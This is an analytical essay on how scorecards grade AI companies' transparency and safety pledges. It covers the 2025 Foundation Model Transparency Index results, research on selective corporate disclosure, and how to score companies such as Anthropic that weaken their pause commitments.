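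In 2025, the average fell to 40.69. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that this was still four points above the 2023 average. By then the team had changed most of the test, with 55 indicators new, 36 modified and only nine unchanged. The companies had changed too. The nine that returned from 2024 averaged 49.2, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Adding the newcomers lowered the 2025 average by 8.5 points, about half of the fall from 58.

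Wan and colleagues give scores in both years for eight of the nine returning companies.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
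| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

(One passage of the paper gives Meta 28 and Anthropic 43, but the figures in the table match its averages.)

The average score for these eight fell from 52.9 to 47.1, mostly because of drops at Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The other six, which kept filing reports, averaged 52.8 in 2024 and 52.2 in 2025. Their average barely changed because large gains at IBM and Writer offset large losses at Meta and OpenAI. The ninth returning company, AI21 Labs, also kept filing, and its score fell slightly.

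Comparing a company's answers to the same question from year to year is the surest way to find a real decline in openness, because changes to the indicators can't explain the difference. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company disclosed this in 2025. OpenAI's documents also described how it detected misuse of GPT-4 and punished it with warnings, suspensions and bans, but its document for the o3 model contained far less about enforcement. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

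Other losses are harder to interpret. Mistral lost the point for releasing its model's weights because the index graded a different flagship model each year, Mistral 7B, an open model, in 2024 and Medium 3, a closed one, in 2025. The lost point reflects a real difference between the two models, but it does not show that Mistral stopped releasing open models.

A grader who revises a scorecard should keep some items unchanged and publish a separate average for them. The 2025 team had nine unchanged indicators for nine companies, which allowed 81 direct comparisons. Editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index are easier to compare, since 35 of the 37 indicators in the Summer 2026 edition come from the previous one.

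No 2026 edition of the Transparency Index seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The paper by Wan and colleagues came out in a journal that year, but it reports the 2025 scores. The EU AI Act will complicate comparisons with any later edition. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the team aligned its 2025 indicators with the official template. Higher scores on those items could therefore result from the law rather than the index.

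### Why companies that write their own reports score higher

The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54.1, and the six that the team researched itself averaged 25.0. At least three factors besides openness contribute to this gap, so it doesn't show that the first group is twice as open.

One reason companies that write their own reports score higher is that they can disclose things no search could find, such as an organisation chart. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other resources for building a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. The figure was 17% for indicators about the model itself and 22% for those about its use. This part of the gap in scores reflects what companies will disclose when asked, which is still a form of openness.

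The team could also miss relevant information. For the six companies it researched, an AI agent found more than the human team on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the humans found more on eight. The team combined both sets of findings, but each search missed so much that both probably missed some of the same documents.

Finally, companies that agree to write a report may already be more open. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as open weights or documentation, where writing a report should give no advantage. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. Every company passed two of the six, so the averages on the remaining four were 2.6 and 1.5, which means the report writers did about 70% better. Self-selection therefore seems to explain a good part of the gap, although four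 indicators are too few to measure how much.

A company's business also matters. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and they average 77.7. The other four companies that wrote reports average 36.5, and all four scored below Anthropic, which got 46 with a report written by the team. Writing a report therefore doesn't guarantee openness, and a company can score reasonably well without writing one.

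Effort can still help a company's score. In 2025, the team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and IBM copied the format of nearly all of them, which made its report easier to grade. The report also included information that few other companies gave, such as an estimate of $10 million for the total cost of its model. Large developers seem to have less reason to make this effort. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

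Companies can also decline to take part. The team contacted 19 companies in 2024 and 14 filed reports, but in 2025 it contacted 23 and only 7 did. One company replied that it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a business that sells to enterprises, and a third that its team was too busy. Some companies that did engage put their refusals in writing, which earns no point but gives readers more information than a blank. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary. Google declined 30 and sometimes gave a specific reason, for example that details of its training data could help someone poison it.

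### How the right of reply works

Many scorecards let companies respond to their marks before publication. For the 2025 Transparency Index, even companies that had not written a report could reply, and the team asked for a first response within a week. Emails and video calls followed. These replies raised the average score by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points.

These gains have several causes. A company may point out a document that the team missed or explain a sentence that the team misread, and either correction makes the score more accurate. It may also publish something new to earn the point, in which case the original score was right when it was given. The team also adjusted a few scores as it made its standards more consistent across companies. Readers would understand the final score better if the team labelled each change and published the scores from before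 and after the company's reply.

A company that doesn't reply gets none of this help. Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same mark on 88 of the 100 indicators, and their final scores work out to 26 for Alibaba and 32 for DeepSeek. Neither wrote a report, but DeepSeek responded to its draft scores, and Wan and colleagues do not list Alibaba among the companies that did. DeepSeek's six-point lead is smaller than the average gain from replying. DeepSeek also published more about its computing power, so the reply may not explain the whole lead, but the lead is still weak evidence that DeepSeek is more open.

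Large companies have an advantage because they have more staff to find the answers and persuade legal and technical colleagues to release them. Companies that wrote reports had four weeks to do so, with up to two more on request. The paper's acknowledgments list seven people at Google, six at Mistral and two at AI21 Labs for their help. Yet AI21 Labs had the largest gain, and Mistral scored 18. Having more staff makes it easier to reply, but the company must also be willing to disclose information.

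A grader can reduce the advantage by sending each company a short list of the points it is closest to earning and the detail missing from each. For companies that don't reply, a second person should repeat the search, since nobody at the company will catch any mistakes.

### What research on selective disclosure found

Companies that know they will be graded may also publish the good news and leave out the rest. Economists and management researchers have studied this in environmental reporting, where critics call it greenwash. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines it as disclosing positive information about a company's environmental or social record, without fully disclosing the negative, to create an overly positive image.

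Companies can mislead readers even when every fact they publish is true. Under a US government programme for reporting greenhouse gases, companies could report on single projects instead of their total emissions. Electric utilities that took part reported reductions between 1995 and 2003, but their actual emissions rose. Utilities outside the programme cut their emissions over the same years.

#### Why exposure can make companies say less

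Lyon and Maxwell model a company with two activities, each of which turns out well or badly. The company may or may not learn each result, and outsiders can't tell what it knows. It can prove any result it has learned, but it cannot lie. An activist may audit a company that publishes only good news, and penalise it if it hid a failure.

Consider a company that knows it has one success and one failure. Suppose companies have an even chance of learning each result, and readers value a company by how many successes they expect it to have. A company with a good reputation succeeds 80% of the time and one with a poor reputation 30%. If there are audits, the expected penalty for hiding a failure is worth one success. The model then gives these values:

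| What the company publishes | Good reputation | Poor reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 1 | 1 |
| Only the success, no audits | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| Only the success, with audits | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Nothing | About 1.3 | About 0.35 |

Without audits, both companies do best by publishing only the success. With audits, the company with the poor reputation publishes both the success and the failure, because readers expect little from it and the success is worth showing. The threat of a backlash makes the company with the good reputation "clam up," in Lyon and Maxwell's phrase. It publishes nothing because readers already think well of it, and admitting the failure would hurt it more than silence.

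If the expected penalty is large enough, a company with mixed results discloses nothing when its success rate is above 1/(2 − *θ*), where *θ* is the chance that it knows each result. That threshold is two-thirds in the example, and it rises towards 100% as *θ* does, because readers become less likely to attribute silence to ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that encourage companies to measure their environmental effects.

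#### Who discloses selectively

*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) summarises a study published as *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, which covers 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007.

The researchers measured selective disclosure as the share of relevant environmental indicators a company disclosed minus the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators represented. An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel gives the example of a railway that discloses 22 of 27 pollutants, or 81%. If those 22 cause only 51% of its damage, its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means the company looks more transparent than it is.

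Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. The effect was especially strong in countries with many environmental groups or with strong civil liberties and political rights. It was also stronger for companies based in more globalised countries and those listed on a foreign stock exchange. Marquis and colleagues think that heavy polluters attract more scrutiny, so they risk more by misleading people. The result fits the prediction that companies with poor reputations respond to pressure by disclosing more.

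The study cannot prove that scrutiny caused the difference, and it relies on a data firm's estimates of the damage. Its measure also gives a score of zero both to companies that disclose nothing and to those that disclose everything. The researchers found nearly identical results when they excluded companies that disclosed nothing, but a grader who uses the measure should also report how much each company discloses.

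#### What carries over to AI companies

It is useful to compare what AI companies disclose with what matters most. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. A scorecard that counts both items equally rewards a company for choosing the more flattering one. Graders could mark the most important items before scoring and publish a separate total for them. But they would have to choose those items by judgement, because nobody has priced the harms from AI the way environmental researchers have priced a ton of pollution.

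The finding about scrutiny fits AI less well. Of the six companies in every edition of the index, Meta and OpenAI, which both receive a lot of public attention, were the most transparent in 2023 and the least in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest other pressures, such as competition over computing power, and copyright lawsuits that discourage disclosure about training data. Six companies are too few to separate these effects.

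The falls at Meta and OpenAI also don't test Lyon and Maxwell's model, because the index has nothing like the model's penalty and takes no points away for an incomplete answer. Like the theory of silence, the model assumes that companies cannot lie. It also assumes that the truth eventually comes out, but many claims about AI safety are hard to check at any time. The model's warning still applies to graders who criticise incomplete reports harshly and pay little attention to companies that publish none.

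Companies also write disclosures for audiences other than graders. Research described in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* found that growing companies and those seeking approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate their environmental record, while others understated theirs. AI companies also write for investors, courts and regulators, so a change that follows a scorecard may be meant for one of them.

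### Promises that companies weaken or withdraw

Companies can change their promises as well as their disclosures. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits.

| Company | Framework the institute graded | Change the institute or its reviewers described |
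|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.2, 29 April 2026 | A commitment to pause became a commitment to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | The company may adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | The company in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions |
| Meta | Version 2, 7 April 2026 | The company retreated from its pause commitments |

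Reporting only that four companies weakened their pledges leaves out differences in the size and date of the changes. OpenAI's framework was already in force when the institute published its previous edition in December 2025, so it isn't evidence of a new retreat in 2026. The institute's grading sheet also records that this framework still calls for halting development at its "Critical" level.

#### Anthropic's change

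Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said the system "implicitly requires" Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

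Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when development outpaced its safety measures, citing increased competition and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's argument that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." It adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. None of these reasons involves scorecards, so there is no sign that grading caused the change.

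The new policy also added commitments, with sections on risk reports and outside reviews of them. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A reader could reasonably prefer a published risk report to a promise that the company might not keep. But a grader should not treat the report as a replacement for a pause, because a pause would have limited the danger that the report describes.

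People also disagree about how firm the original promise was. The word "implicitly" leaves some room for doubt. But in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless.

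The policy kept changing after February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and the institute graded version 3.2, dated 29 April. Anthropic updated its policy page again on 26 May. Graders should save a copy of each version and name the one they scored, or readers will later compare the grade with a different text.

#### Three ways to grade a changed promise

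When a company revises a promise, a grader can score the current text, hold the company to the original, or record the change as a separate item. The choice affects whether companies will make specific promises and whether they will keep them.

Suppose a specific promise earns 10 points and a vague one earns 4, and a company replaces its specific promise with the vague one. Under the first method, it gets 4 points. Under the second, it gets zero for breaking its word. Under the third, it gets 4 points for the current text minus a deduction for the change, which is 2 points in this example.

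| Method | Mark after weakening | Points lost by weakening | When a specific promise scores better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the current text | 4 | 6 | Always, unless the company is certain to weaken it |
| Hold the company to the original | 0 | 10 | If the chance of weakening it is below 60% |
| Record the change and deduct 2 | 2 | 8 | If the chance of weakening it is below 75% |

The last column compares the company with one that was vague from the start and still has its 4 points. The specific promise has the higher expected mark when *p* is less than 6/(6 + *D*), where *p* is the chance that the company will weaken its promise and *D* is how far its mark would then fall below 4. A larger penalty gives companies more reason to keep a specific promise but less reason to make one.

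Scoring the current text shows readers what protection the company offers now, and it lets a company correct a mistaken policy. But a company can also earn points for a bold promise while it requires nothing of the company, then drop the promise when it starts to matter. The Summer 2026 index may show how little dropping a promise can affect a company's grades. Anthropic kept the highest grade for its safety framework and its overall score barely changed, although the panel weighed much else besides the pause.

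Holding companies to their original promises makes those promises more useful to people who rely on them, but a company that promised nothing specific can then get a better grade than one that retreated from a specific promise. Mowshowitz describes a similar worry among observers, who ask why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Losing some promises may be acceptable, because the penalty in the example deters only companies that think they are more likely than not to retreat, and readers may be better off without those promises.

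If the scorecard records changes as a separate item, the grader doesn't have to choose between the old text and the new one. The grader scores the current text and, beside it, quotes the old and new sentences with the date of the change and the company's reason. The entry should also note whether the company gave notice and how close it was to the point where the promise would have required action. Dropping a pause commitment years before it could apply is less serious than dropping it as the company's models reach the limit.

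The same item can record promises that companies strengthen. It also removes the easy gain from withdrawing a broken promise (see the section on partial commitments). If the promise had a fixed term, or a government accepted it in place of a rule, the grader should keep scoring the original promise until the term ends or the government releases the company.

Companies can also write the condition into the promise from the start, for example by pledging to pause only if their main competitors do. The institute's reviewers object that such terms encourage a race to the bottom, since each company can wait for the others. The companies argue that pausing alone would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. A grader doesn't have to settle this dispute to score the promise. A conditional promise should score lower than an unconditional one, because it protects people in fewer situations,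 but higher than a vague one if outsiders can tell when the condition has been met.
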